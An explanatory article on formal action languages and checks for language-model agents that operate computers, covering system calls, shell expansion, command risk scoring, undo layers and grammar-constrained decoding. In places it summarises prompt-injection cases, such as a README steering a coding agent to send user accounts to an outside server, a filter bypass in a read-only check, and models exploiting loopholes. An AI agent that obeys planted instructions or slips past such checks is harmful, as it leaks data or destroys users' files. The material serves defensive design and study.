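# Formal action languages for language models that control operating systems

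## What is a formal action language, and how do actions reach the kernel?

An agent is a language model in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model writes. When those actions operate a computer, most of their lasting effects pass through the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, devices and processes. A formal action language gives these actions an exact grammar and a defined meaning, so a program can decide which ones to allow before anything runs. Many agents instead write shell commands, the text a person types at a terminal. Whatever supervises those agents then has to work out what each command does from its text or its effects.

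### From a request to a deleted file

When a user types "delete foo.txt and bar.txt" into an agent, the model receives that sentence as part of a longer prompt. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and in similar programs. The runtime, the program that runs the loop, assembles a prompt from the agent's stored identity, its memory, the session so far and descriptions of the available tools. It adds the user's message and sends everything to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the runtime parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the task ends or the loop reaches a step limit.

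For this request the output might be the shell command `rm foo.txt bar.txt`. According to *Shell Operation*, a page in GNU's manual for the Bash shell, Bash breaks the text into words and operators, parses them into commands, performs expansions, and sets up redirections of input and output before executing the command. Expansion makes a command harder to check. If the model had written `rm *.txt`, Bash would have replaced the pattern with the names of the matching files, so the text alone would not show how many files would be deleted.

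Bash then starts `rm` as a new process with a list of arguments. To remove a file, that process has to make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do something on its behalf. Here the call is `unlink` or its variant `unlinkat`. Each call takes one path, so removing two files takes two calls, and the first can succeed even if the second fails. According to Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*, the process needs write permission on the directory that holds the name and search permission on every directory along the path. The call also fails if the path leads to a directory, if the file is marked immutable or append-only, or if the filesystem is read-only. The kernel resolves a relative path such as `foo.txt` from a starting directory, usually the one the process is working in, so the same command can delete different files depending on that directory.

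A successful call may also do less than the user expects. For example, `unlink` removes a name for a file, but the file's contents are deleted only if that was the last name and no process still has the file open.

A check can sit at any of these points, and the information available changes from one to the next:

| Point on the path | What a check can read | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The wording | The action the model will choose |
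| Model's output | The command or tool call | Expanded names, and the behaviour of any program the command starts |
| Shell, after expansion | The actual argument list | What the program will do with it |
| Entry to a system call | The call's number and raw argument values | The text of the path, and the purpose |
| Kernel, after it has found the file | The process and the file concerned | The request and the model's reasons |

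The Linux kernel documentation page *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes a facility that runs a small filter on each system call a process makes. For `unlinkat`, the call that deletes a file, the filter receives the filename only as a pointer, the memory address where the text "foo.txt" is stored. Filters may not follow pointers, because a program could change the text between the check and the use. A seccomp filter can therefore block all deletion by a process and any children it starts, but it cannot allow a process to delete `foo.txt` while stopping it from deleting `bar.txt`.

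A check placed closer to the kernel covers more of an agent's actions but has less context for interpreting them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that sets out to tidy some code, reads a malicious web page and plants a backdoor instead. A monitor of tool calls might record a successful "execute script", and a monitor of system calls would record a Bash process writing to a file, but neither record would look alarming. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that the tool-call record can also miss what generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes do on their own.

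One response is to check both the tool call and the system calls that follow from it. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a first check evaluates the tool call against the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and the tool's declared needs, and uses these to compute a list of permitted system calls. The kernel then restricts the tool and all its descendants to that list. This prevents a tool from passing the first check and then doing something else, but the protection depends on the first check producing the right list.

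An action can also change between the user's request and its execution. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a request becomes a goal, then a plan, then tool calls, then a concrete operation with all its parameters set, and how an approval may cover an earlier version than the one that runs. For example, a user who approves "remove the two text files" has not approved removing `foo.txt` from whichever directory the process is in. They call the last point at which the action can still be denied the "execution boundary", and they want the check there to apply to the final operation.

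### Two senses of "kernel-level operation"

The term "kernel-level operation" can mean work the kernel does with its own code at a process's request, such as deleting a file, or it can mean putting new code into the kernel. On Linux, the usual way to add code is eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after an automatic safety check. Zheng and colleagues used eBPF programs to record what agents' processes did, and Pirch and colleagues used them to detect whether attacks on agents had worked. An agent could also write one, for example to log every deletion on the machine.

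The new code also enters through a system call, but checking it differs from checking a call such as `unlinkat`, where a checker has to decide whether this process may remove this name. For loaded code, the checker has to determine what the program could do at every later event that triggers it, whether it always finishes, and whether it accesses only its own memory.

### The parts of a formal action language

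Take a toy language for the deletion task. Its grammar fixes which strings count as actions at all:

```
plan   ::= action | action ; plan
action ::= read(path) | copy(path, path) | delete(path)
```

This grammar accepts `delete(foo.txt); delete(bar.txt)` as a plan but not `rm *.txt`. Types further restrict the values each argument can take. If `path` must name an ordinary file inside the project directory, `delete(/etc)` fits the grammar but fails the type check.

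The third part is the meaning of each action, which specifies what must be true before it (the precondition), what will be true after it (the postcondition), and what it leaves unchanged. For `delete(p)`, the name p exists beforehand and is gone afterwards, and every other name stays. A careful definition refers to names rather than contents because of how `unlink` works. The policy is a further layer on top of these parts, and contains the rules the checker uses to judge an action, such as "delete only files the user has named". Grammar, types and meaning can stay fixed for years while the policy changes with every task. *ActGov* (2026) writes the checker's decision as a function V : R × P → {allow, deny}, where R contains short structured records of proposed tool calls and P is the policy set. The long and possibly poisoned conversation that led to the call is not an input.

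*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a working example from Google DeepMind, defines eleven abstract actions, including read, copy, delete and upload to the network. It specifies what these actions mean in terms of security labels. The state is a triple ⟨T, P, σ⟩, where T is a label for everything the agent has read so far, P is the agent's privilege level, and σ gives the label of each file or network address r. Reading r raises T to T ⊔ σ(r), the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both T and σ(r). Copying gives the source's label to the destination, and deleting resets the deleted file's labels to the least restrictive value. One simplified policy rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

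The labels let the checker treat identical commands differently. In the running example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, which the rule allows. The agent then copies a sensitive inventory over the report and issues the identical upload command again. The report's label is now Sensitive, so the rule denies the upload.

Tether's definition of deletion doesn't cover whether the user can recover the file. This isn't a flaw in a system built to stop leaks, but a guarantee covers only what the written definitions describe. The model writes ordinary shell commands rather than Tether's language. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the filesystem, records the system calls, translates them into abstract actions, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them. So a model can write formal actions directly, or a checker can reconstruct them from the system calls its commands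 make.

The term "action language" also names an older family of logics. In *Action Languages*, Gelfond and Lifschitz describe them as formal models of the parts of natural language that people use to talk about the effects of actions.

### From prose to typed programs

Formats differ in how much a checker can verify, and prose allows the least. "Please remove the two text files" has no exact grammar or fixed meaning, so a program cannot reliably determine which action it describes.

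Bash has a grammar, so a checker can parse its commands. But a command's effects depend mostly on the current directory, shell expansions and the programs it starts. For example, `python cleanup.py` is a valid command, but a checker can infer almost nothing about its effects from its text.

With a JSON tool call, the model fills in a structured form, such as `{"tool": "delete_files", "paths": ["foo.txt", "bar.txt"]}`, and a checker can compare each path with a list. But if the tool is `bash` and its one argument is a command, the checker still has to work out what a piece of shell code will do. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) deliberately wraps shell code in a structured format like this. It uses constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would take the output outside a grammar, to make every response fit one of two simple patterns,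 and a parser turns the result into a typed action. The parser can find exactly where the code begins and ends, but it can't determine from the format what the code does, so a sandbox has to contain it. Even a well-designed tool call depends on the tool's name referring to the intended program. Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious add-on could alter the list of directories in which the system looks for programs, so that a trusted name leads to a different program.

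Restricted plans, like those in the toy language above, cannot contain arbitrary code. The checker can examine every action in a plan and the order of the actions.

Typed programs bring back variables, loops and conditions, and use the type system to restrict what the program can do. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes Scala code that can reach files, processes and the network only through a library. To use one of these resources, the program must hold a capability, an unforgeable value that stands for the resource. The compiler tracks capabilities in the types, so it can establish that a function without any capabilities cannot access these resources. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats the model as an operation inside a typed language. Each call to the model specifies a return type and yields either a value of that type or nothing. The paper proves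 that adding this operation preserves every property the type system guaranteed, without assuming anything about what the model will write.

The order of the last two is debatable, because a checker can compute the exact outcome of a short list of deletions but often can't for a program with loops. Typed programs come last because they allow firm conclusions about much richer behaviour.

### What a checker can promise

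*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) represents a plan as a sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and a safety property as a formula φ. The notation π ⊨ φ means that the plan satisfies the property. A checker is sound for φ if it accepts π only when π ⊨ φ.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that refuses every plan is sound. The difficulty is avoiding false rejections, which are refusals of plans that satisfy φ. Suppose φ is "no file disappears except foo.txt and bar.txt", and the model writes `rm $(cat list.txt)`, which deletes whatever files `list.txt` names. A sound checker that reads only the command has to refuse it, even when the list contains exactly those two names. Tether also makes false rejections, because it treats any script that reads one file and later writes another as having moved data between them. Sistla and colleagues report that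 it wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one coding benchmark and 5.0% on another, while it stopped every attack within its scope. That scope excludes background services that Tether cannot trace and attacks that break no rule about data flow. Across 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found no method that was sound, complete (free of false rejections), scalable, true to the meaning of the task and able to leave the agent useful.

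Any such promise also depends on a trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Tether's contains the operating system's kernel, the system-call tracer, the filesystem layer, the network proxy, the code that infers abstract actions, and parts of Lean, the proof language the policy engine is written in. The main attraction of the approach is that the trusted base excludes the language model. A prompt instruction such as "never delete anything else" works only if the model complies, which puts the model at the centre of the trusted base.

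The standard design for an enforcing component is the reference monitor, described in Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for a US Air Force panel worried about users with legitimate access and hostile intent. A reference monitor compares every reference to a program, file or device with a list of what the user may do. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The study found that a Honeywell operating system of the time failed the second requirement, because its memory checks stopped whenever the supervisor program acted on a user's behalf, and the third, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions made it far too big. NIST's *general reference monitor concept*, a current glossary entry from the US standards agency, extends the idea to any mechanism that enforces a constraint.

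Tether's guarantee depends on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code and would also fail Anderson's size test. Agent runtimes have a more basic problem. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, the tools to system calls and the runtime to the kernel, but they observe that many agents run all of these in a single zone of trust, with no protected layer underneath. All sixteen of their attacks worked against OpenClaw, and seven worked against IronClaw, a rewrite focused mainly on security.

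### Where the danger comes from

The simplest source is model error. The model mistakes the directory, or invents a file name that happens to exist.

Another is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in the data it reads. Zheng and colleagues staged a case in which a software project's README file directed a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, in what looked like a build step. Pirch and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that instructions and data reach a model in one stream of text, and current models cannot reliably tell them apart.

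The model may also pursue harmful ends of its own. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* describes models that take an objective literally at people's expense, and models that, under pressure, exploit a loophole instead of solving the problem.

Sistla and colleagues assume the worst case, an adversary who chooses every command and knows the policy but cannot alter the monitor. A guarantee that holds under that assumption also covers honest mistakes, because the monitor checks actions regardless of the motive behind them. Protection against mistakes doesn't necessarily extend to adversaries. A filter for well-known slips such as `rm -rf /` may protect the user from a careless model but do little against one that is looking for another way to delete the same files.

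Because the check ignores why the model chose an action, it can also allow harmful ones. Suppose an injected sentence leads the model to delete `foo.txt`, which the user wanted to keep, and the policy allows deletion anywhere in the project directory. The action is grammatical, well typed and permitted, so the system deletes the file. Wu and colleagues concede that their own scheme can require an action to match a recorded statement of intent but cannot establish that the statement matches what the user wanted.

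## Why are prose requests and shell commands hard to check in advance?

A prose request is hard to check in advance because it leaves choices open. A Bash command has an exact meaning, but it is also hard to check because that meaning depends on things outside its text.

### Requests leave choices open

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a design for a shell that accepts ordinary language, discusses the request "Delete all log files in the /logs directory." This seemingly precise request doesn't specify whether to include subdirectories, what counts as a log file, or whether to delete hidden files such as `.system.log`. People are likely to run into these questions when they write the deletion by hand, but may never notice them when they type a prompt.

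Two careful readers could interpret the same prose request differently without either misreading it, so no checker can decide from the request alone whether `rm /logs/*.log` is the right action. Prose rules, including those in the instruction files that coding agents read, have the same problem. Somebody first has to decide what the words cover, for example by listing exact paths. If a model decides, the checker can only compare the action with the model's interpretation.

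### What the text of a command leaves out

Bash constructs have defined meanings. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) mathematically defines the shell language in POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems. The definition also runs as a working shell, and its core is about a thousand lines long. But the standard leaves some behaviour open, using the word "unspecified" 70 times in its sections on the shell, so two shells can treat the same text differently.

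Expansion is a bigger difficulty for a checker, and it has four stages. The shell first replaces `~` with a home directory, variables with their values, `$(...)` with the output of the command inside it, and arithmetic with its result. It then splits unquoted results into separate arguments at spaces, replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with matching filenames, and finally removes quotation marks. If the variable `x` holds `my file.txt`, then `rm "$x"` tries to delete one file, while `rm $x` tries to delete two, `my` and `file.txt`. Because the first stage can run any program, a checker may have to execute code to learn what the arguments are.

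Expansion can change which files a command deletes. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, gives the example of a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, a games platform. An early line in the updater's script was meant to store the installation directory in a variable called `STEAMROOT`. Hundreds of lines later, the script ran `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` to clear that directory. When a user started the script from inside its own directory, the early line failed and left the variable empty. The deletion then expanded to `rm -rf /*`, which removes every file the user has permission to delete.

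Even the syntax of a shell script can depend on what happens when it runs. A POSIX script can define an alias, a word that stands for other text, and make it stand for the keyword `for` only if another program succeeds. A later line that uses the alias is then either a valid loop or a syntax error, depending on whether that program succeeded. According to FOSDEM's *Parsing Posix [S]hell*, a summary of a talk about a shell parser, parsing shell scripts without running them is undecidable, which means that no program can do it correctly for every script.

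### Undecidable in general, often easy in particular

The behaviour of scripts is undecidable too. Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition*, point out that Bash is Turing-complete, which means that it can express any computation. It follows that no program can decide, for every pair of Bash programs, whether they are equivalent. To see why, let P be any computation in Bash that touches no files, and compare these two scripts:

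```
P; rm foo.txt
P; true
```

Suppose one script runs a program P and then deletes `foo.txt`, while a second runs P and then the command `true`, which does nothing. If P finishes, the first script deletes `foo.txt` and the second doesn't. If P runs forever, neither script gets past it, so they behave identically. A program that could always decide whether two scripts behave identically could therefore decide whether any given P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P.

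The same construction applies to safety checks. To decide whether the first script ever deletes `foo.txt`, a checker must determine whether P finishes. A sound checker that always gives an answer must therefore reject some harmless scripts.

But this result is about all possible scripts, and many single commands are easy to analyse. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) derives descriptions of commands automatically. A language model reads a command's manual page and lists its flags and argument types. Caruca then runs the command in a sandbox with many combinations of flags, on paths that lead to a file, a directory or nothing, and records the system calls and changes to files. For `rm`, it generates about 8.7 million combinations. The recordings show that plain `rm p` deletes an ordinary file and fails if `p` is missing or a directory. The flag `-r` lets it delete directories, and `-f`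 makes it ignore a missing path.

Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, write such results as a precondition, a command and a postcondition. In words, their entry for a forced recursive deletion is:

{p is an existing file or directory} `rm -f -r p` {p does not exist, and the exit code is 0}

This is close to the definition of `delete(p)` in a formal action language. Caruca produced correct descriptions for 59 of 60 commands, but they come from tests, which can miss cases. By default, Caruca tries at most four flags and options together, which covers 99.998% of the uses in a large collection of scripts from GitHub. It does not vary environment variables.

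With descriptions like these, a program can also analyse whole scripts. SaSh, built by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, uses symbolic execution, which means it follows a script using symbols in place of unknown values. In the Steam script, it considers what happens if the early line succeeds and what happens if it fails. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together, to check whether either case leads to a dangerous deletion. SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 scripts and gave no false warnings about them once they were fixed. It missed a bug in a Debian installation script that deleted a directory the user had named when the user only wanted a list of packages, because it had no way to tell this from a deletion the user wanted.

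A script can pass SaSh's checks and still be unsafe. To keep the number of cases manageable, SaSh assumes that most commands succeed, follows many loops for only three iterations, and treats commands it has no description for as having no effects. These choices make sense for finding bugs in scripts that people wrote in good faith, but they would be much less suitable for checking scripts written by an adversary.

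Unlike a tool that analyses a script in advance, a checker that runs just before a command can look up the current directory and the values of variables. In *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues use this approach to speed up scripts, alternating between analysis and execution. A safety check made this way could still fail, because another process could change the files between the check and the command.

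### Judging whether a command matches a request

Even if a checker could predict exactly what a command would do, it would still have to determine whether that was what the user asked for. Researchers who train models to translate English into Bash face the same problem when they grade the models' answers.

The NLC2CMD competition ran from July to November 2020. One task can have many correct answers, and Agarwal and colleagues note that `tree`, `ls -R` and `find` can all list the files under a folder. The organisers graded answers without running them, by comparing each with one or more reference commands. The grading went through the programs named in a command in order. A wrong program scored −1, and a correct one scored (1 + S)/2, where S compares the predicted flags F with the reference flags G:

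S = (2|F ∩ G| − |F ∪ G|) / max(|F|, |G|)

The final score averaged these values and weighted them by the model's stated confidence. The winning team scored 0.532. The formula ignores arguments, including file names. If the only reference is `rm -r build`, a fully confident answer of `rm -r thesis` gets a perfect 1 despite deleting the wrong directory, while `find build -delete`, which removes the right one, gets −1. The organisers left out arguments partly because they were thinking of tools that suggest the form of a command for a person to complete.

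Running both commands and comparing the results works better, but it can also mislead. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if a folder contains only `.txt` files, deleting everything and deleting only the `.txt` files leave the same empty folder.

In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) checked an earlier test set of 224 requests paired with commands by hand and rejected 113 of the pairs. Eleven were duplicates, and the others had an unclear or impossible request, a wrong command or a broken test environment. They then built a set of 300 tasks with two correct commands each and used it to test grading methods. Each method had to recognise 300 equivalent pairs of commands and reject 300 non-equivalent pairs. The NLC2CMD formula was right 60% of the time. GPT-4 was right 76% of the time when given only the commands, and 95% when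 also given the output from running them.

The 95% probably overstates how well this method would work as a safety check. The non-equivalent pairs came from shifting one column of commands by ten rows, which paired each command with one for a different task. The test therefore included few near misses, such as the right deletion in the wrong directory. The method also needs a correct command to compare against, which an agent's checker doesn't have.

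GPT-4o, the best model in the translation test, got 74% of tasks right. That figure describes models from 2024, but one of the failures would matter with any model. Asked to remove all empty folders under a directory, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a suitable `find` command and then added `rm -f /dev/null`, which deletes a special file that many programs use to discard output. The deletion corrupted the test container. A check that only looked for the requested result could have passed the whole command, because the first part did what the user asked. To catch the addition, a checker needs a frame condition, which states what the action leaves unchanged.

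### CARE: scoring a command before it runs

Another approach is to estimate how dangerous a command looks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, do this for one command at a time. CARE receives the command and some information about the file system, such as the location of the project directory. It does not receive the user's request or the conversation. It works in five steps before it reaches a total:

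1. It rewrites the command in a standard form, removing wrappers such as `bash -c "..."` and undoing simple disguises, without running anything.
2. It parses the result and scores its structure from 0 to 1. An ordinary pipe between two commands scores 0.05, and a pipe that feeds text to an interpreter scores 1. If parsing fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE denies the command.
3. It scores the command's meaning using a list of about 250 command names. Reading scores 0, local copying 0.15, network transfers 0.40, changes to permissions 0.75 and destructive operations 1, with additions for risky flags or targets.
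4. It scores the paths. Reading a system file under `/etc` scores 0.10 and writing to one scores 0.70. Files that hold secrets score at least 0.85 either way, while ordinary project files score 0.
5. It compares the command with 139 dangerous patterns, mostly from public catalogues of attack techniques, and gives more weight to patterns from the more authoritative catalogues.

The total is a weighted sum:

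score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. Between these thresholds, it denies commands with strong evidence against them, such as an attempt to write to a protected path. It sends the rest to a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, with instructions to answer "dangerous" when uncertain.

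For example, `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` copies a project's build files to another machine. The command scored 0.40 for meaning, 0.75 for patterns and 0 for the rest, for a total of 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. The model classified it as safe, and CARE allowed it.

Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked commands that were dangerous) and recall (the share of dangerous commands the guard blocked). In a separate test, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote 600 commands in response to attack prompts from RedCode, a benchmark of risky tasks for coding agents. The last column shows how many of these commands the guard allowed and the sandbox then ran successfully.

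| Guard | F1 | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Mean time | Attack commands that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 ms | 74.83% |
| Language model judges every command | 73.09% | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms | 51.33% |
| CARE without the model judge | 84.99% | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms | 37.33% |
| CARE with the model judge | 85.64% | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms | 52.50% |

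The static rules decided all but 23 of the 549 commands. The model evaluated those 23 and changed the outcome for three, all harmless transfers between machines. Those three changes account for the whole improvement in F1, which was not statistically significant. The system let through 53 of the 220 dangerous commands with or without the model.

In the sandbox test, adding the judge made CARE less safe, because CARE alone blocks every doubtful command and the judge let some through. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the same model wrote the attacks and judged them. The last column counts any attack command that ran successfully, so it is more useful for comparing guards than for estimating real damage.

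### Why a risk score is not a proof

Liu and colleagues call the score an "auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability", so a score of 0.10 doesn't mean a 10% chance of harm. A low score also doesn't prove anything about what the command does, such as that no file disappears except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. CARE's path score is zero for every ordinary project file, whether the user wants to delete it or keep it.

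Even with a stricter threshold, the score can't prove that a command is safe. Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share of dangerous commands that CARE caught without the model judge from 75.91% to 96.82%. At the lower threshold, it still missed seven dangerous commands and blocked 23.10% of safe ones.

The practical value of a score depends on how common dangerous commands are. Liu and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 commands, 1% of them dangerous. CARE with its judge would block about 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of the blocked commands would be harmless. These estimates assume that future commands resemble the test set, but an adversary can keep trying until a command gets through. A proof that covers every command of a given form holds no matter which one the adversary picks.

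A command filter may also interpret a command differently from the shell that runs it, because the shell offers many ways to write the same action. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw recorded in 2025 that let unusually written commands get past Claude Code's check for read-only commands. A filter can also miss harm that an agent spreads over several ordinary-looking commands. The CARE paper places such sequences outside its scope and recommends sandboxing as well.

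### NaSh: inspecting and undoing the result

Even when a check can't settle whether a command is right, a system can make mistakes easier to notice and reverse. Gyawali and colleagues present NaSh as a design for doing this, but report no measurements. The model writes a script instead of issuing system calls one by one, so the user can read and rerun it and other programs can analyse it. NaSh runs the script in a sandbox, then lists every file or directory the script added, changed or deleted. A user who asked to delete log files could see from the list that `.system.log` had also been deleted.

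NaSh would change the real files immediately and save the old versions in a separate layer, which Gyawali and colleagues call an inverse overlay. Usually, a temporary layer like Tether's holds the changes instead, and other programs can't see them until the system accepts them. That is inconvenient if the user needs days to notice a mistake. With NaSh, the user could later restore a single file or undo a whole operation, until they gave up the saved versions or the system discarded them to free disk space.

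Restoring a file doesn't repair everything that depended on it. If one operation installs a software package and a later one installs a second package that needs the first, undoing only the first operation leaves the second package without its dependency. NaSh could use version numbers to detect that two operations had changed the same file, but this kind of dependency is harder to detect.

Restoring saved files can't undo effects outside the computer. If a script sends a private key to a stranger, recovering the local files doesn't make the key secret again. NaSh would therefore block network access and interaction with other processes unless the user allowed them. Gyawali and colleagues also suggest asking the user before each call to an outside service, and showing which local files the outgoing data came from. They propose that services offer their own undo operations, but expect some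 of these to expire and some actions to have no undo at all. A cloud provider might shut down a server that an agent started by mistake but still charge for it.

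## How can a model be made to write only valid actions?

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing anything outside a grammar. It acts earlier than scoring a command or undoing its effects, both of which deal with text the model has already written.

### How the mask works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of text. For each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one. Take the toy language for file operations again, restricted to two files:

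```
plan   ::= action | action ; plan
action ::= read(path) | copy(path, path) | delete(path)
path   ::= foo.txt | bar.txt
```

Suppose the model has written `delete(` and gives the next token these probabilities: 0.4 for `foo`, 0.4 for `notes`, 0.1 for `bar` and 0.1 for `*`. A constrained decoder then does four things:

1. It parses the text so far to find the grammar's state. Here the grammar requires a path.
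2. It works out which tokens could still lead to a complete sentence. `foo` and `bar` could, while `notes` and `*` could not.
3. It masks the other tokens, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises, dividing each remaining probability by their sum so that they add up to 1. The sum is 0.5, so `foo` gets 0.8 and `bar` gets 0.2.

In symbols, let u be the text so far, p(v | u) the model's probability for token v, and A(u) the set of allowed tokens. The decoder picks from a new distribution q:

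q(v | u) = p(v | u) / Z(u) if v is in A(u), and 0 otherwise

Z(u) is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. An end token, which finishes the output, belongs to A(u) only when u is a complete sentence. The model may therefore stop or write a semicolon after `delete(foo.txt)`, but it can only close the bracket after `delete(foo.txt`.

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that every output that finishes this way belongs to the language. Each step leaves the beginning of some sentence in the language, and the end token is available only when the sentence is complete. The proof doesn't cover an output that hits a length limit before finishing. If the limit cuts a plan off at `copy(foo.txt, bar.txt); delete(`, the runtime should discard the whole plan, because running the finished action would carry out only part of it.

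Alpay and Senturk also show that two grammars for the same language always produce the same masks, though one can be far slower to use. The toy grammar builds a plan by adding one action at a time. A rule such as `plan ::= action | plan ; plan` would describe the same plans but allow 4,862 parses of a plan with ten actions. For a similar pair of grammars, they prove that a decoder that tracks every parse needs constant work per token with the first style of rule, but work that grows with the square of the length with the second.

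### Tokens and grammar symbols don't line up

A grammar is written in symbols such as `delete`, `(` and `foo.txt`, but the model writes in tokens from a vocabulary set during training, and their boundaries don't follow those of the symbols. The text `delete(foo.txt)` might be split into the tokens `del`, `ete(f`, `oo` and `.txt)`. The token `ete(f` contains the end of `delete`, the whole of `(` and the start of `foo.txt`. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this token misalignment and consider it the main source of complexity in these tools. The decoder has to know whether each token's characters fit the grammar from the current position, and the vocabulary may exceed 100,000 tokens.

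A lexer and a parser usually check the model's output together. The lexer groups characters into symbols, and the parser checks the order of the symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for operations on bits. After the model writes `(bv`, the parser has registered only the bracket, because the next symbol is incomplete. The lexer has already narrowed that symbol to `bvand`, `bvor` or `bvlshr`, so it can rule out a token such as `x`.

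### Masking distorts the probabilities of whole outputs

A mask guarantees valid form, but it also changes how often the model writes each valid output. Ideally, a decoder would keep the model's relative preferences among complete sentences and only remove the invalid ones. For a sentence x in the language L, that gives:

p(x | L) = p(x) / (sum of p(y) over every sentence y in L)

Masking one token at a time can change the relative probabilities of valid sentences, because the mask checks only whether a token can lead to a valid sentence, not how likely the model is to complete one. Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with strings of five binary digits. Their grammar accepts `00000` and all 16 strings that start with 1. If a model picks every digit at random, each of these 17 strings should have a probability of 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the mask then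 forces four more zeros, so `00000` has a probability of 1/2.

In a language for file operations, the same effect can delete files. Suppose the model starts with `delete(` with probability 0.6 and `read(` with probability 0.4. After `delete(`, it assigns probability 0.98 to `notes.txt`, which the grammar excludes, and 0.01 each to `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. After `read(`, it always names one of the two allowed files. Masking doesn't change the first choice but then forces an allowed path, so 60% of outputs delete `foo.txt` or `bar.txt`. In the model's own distribution, valid deletions have probability 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 and valid reads have probability 0.4, so deletions should make up only 0.012 / 0.412, or about 3%, of valid outputs.

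Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a faster process drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that masking still samples from the distorted distribution when combined with this method.

An exact correction would multiply each allowed token's probability by the chance that the model, without constraints, would go on to finish a valid sentence. Computing that chance is intractable in general, so Özgü and colleagues estimate it with SHIM, a small model trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. SHIM takes the parser's state, the lexer's state and the candidate token as input. On average, its main versions came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. They took at most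 1.25 times as long as masking, while a method that repeatedly resamples took up to 20 times as long.

### Asking and declining must be sentences of the language

Even an exact correction can't help when the best response isn't in the language. Suppose a model is about to choose its next step, and gives 0.5 to a forbidden command, 0.3 to `delete` and 0.2 to asking the user which files to remove:

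| Next step | Model's probability | Masked, grammar without asking | Masked, grammar with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden command | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| `delete` | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ask the user | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Without a way to ask, the mask turns a step the model gave 0.3 into a certainty. Seven-tenths of the model's probability was on something other than deletion, and the output contains no trace of it. The remedy is to make asking and declining part of the language:

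```
output ::= plan | ask(text) | decline(text)
```

The text inside `ask` and `decline` can be free prose, since the runtime only shows it to the user. This rule lets the model ask or decline but doesn't ensure that it will. A decoder that always picks the most probable token would still choose `delete`, which has a probability of 0.6.

A low Z is also a useful warning that the mask has removed most of what the model was likely to write. In the grammar with no action for asking the user, for example, Z is 0.3. A runtime with access to Z could stop when it is low and let the user decide.

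### Does masking make models less accurate?

Several studies from 2024 onwards found that models reason worse when they have to answer in JSON or another fixed format. One explanation was the distortion that masking causes. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this in *The Format Tax* by separating the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They gave ten models mathematics, science, logic and writing tasks in four formats. On reasoning tasks, asking for the format lowered the average score of the six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) by 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

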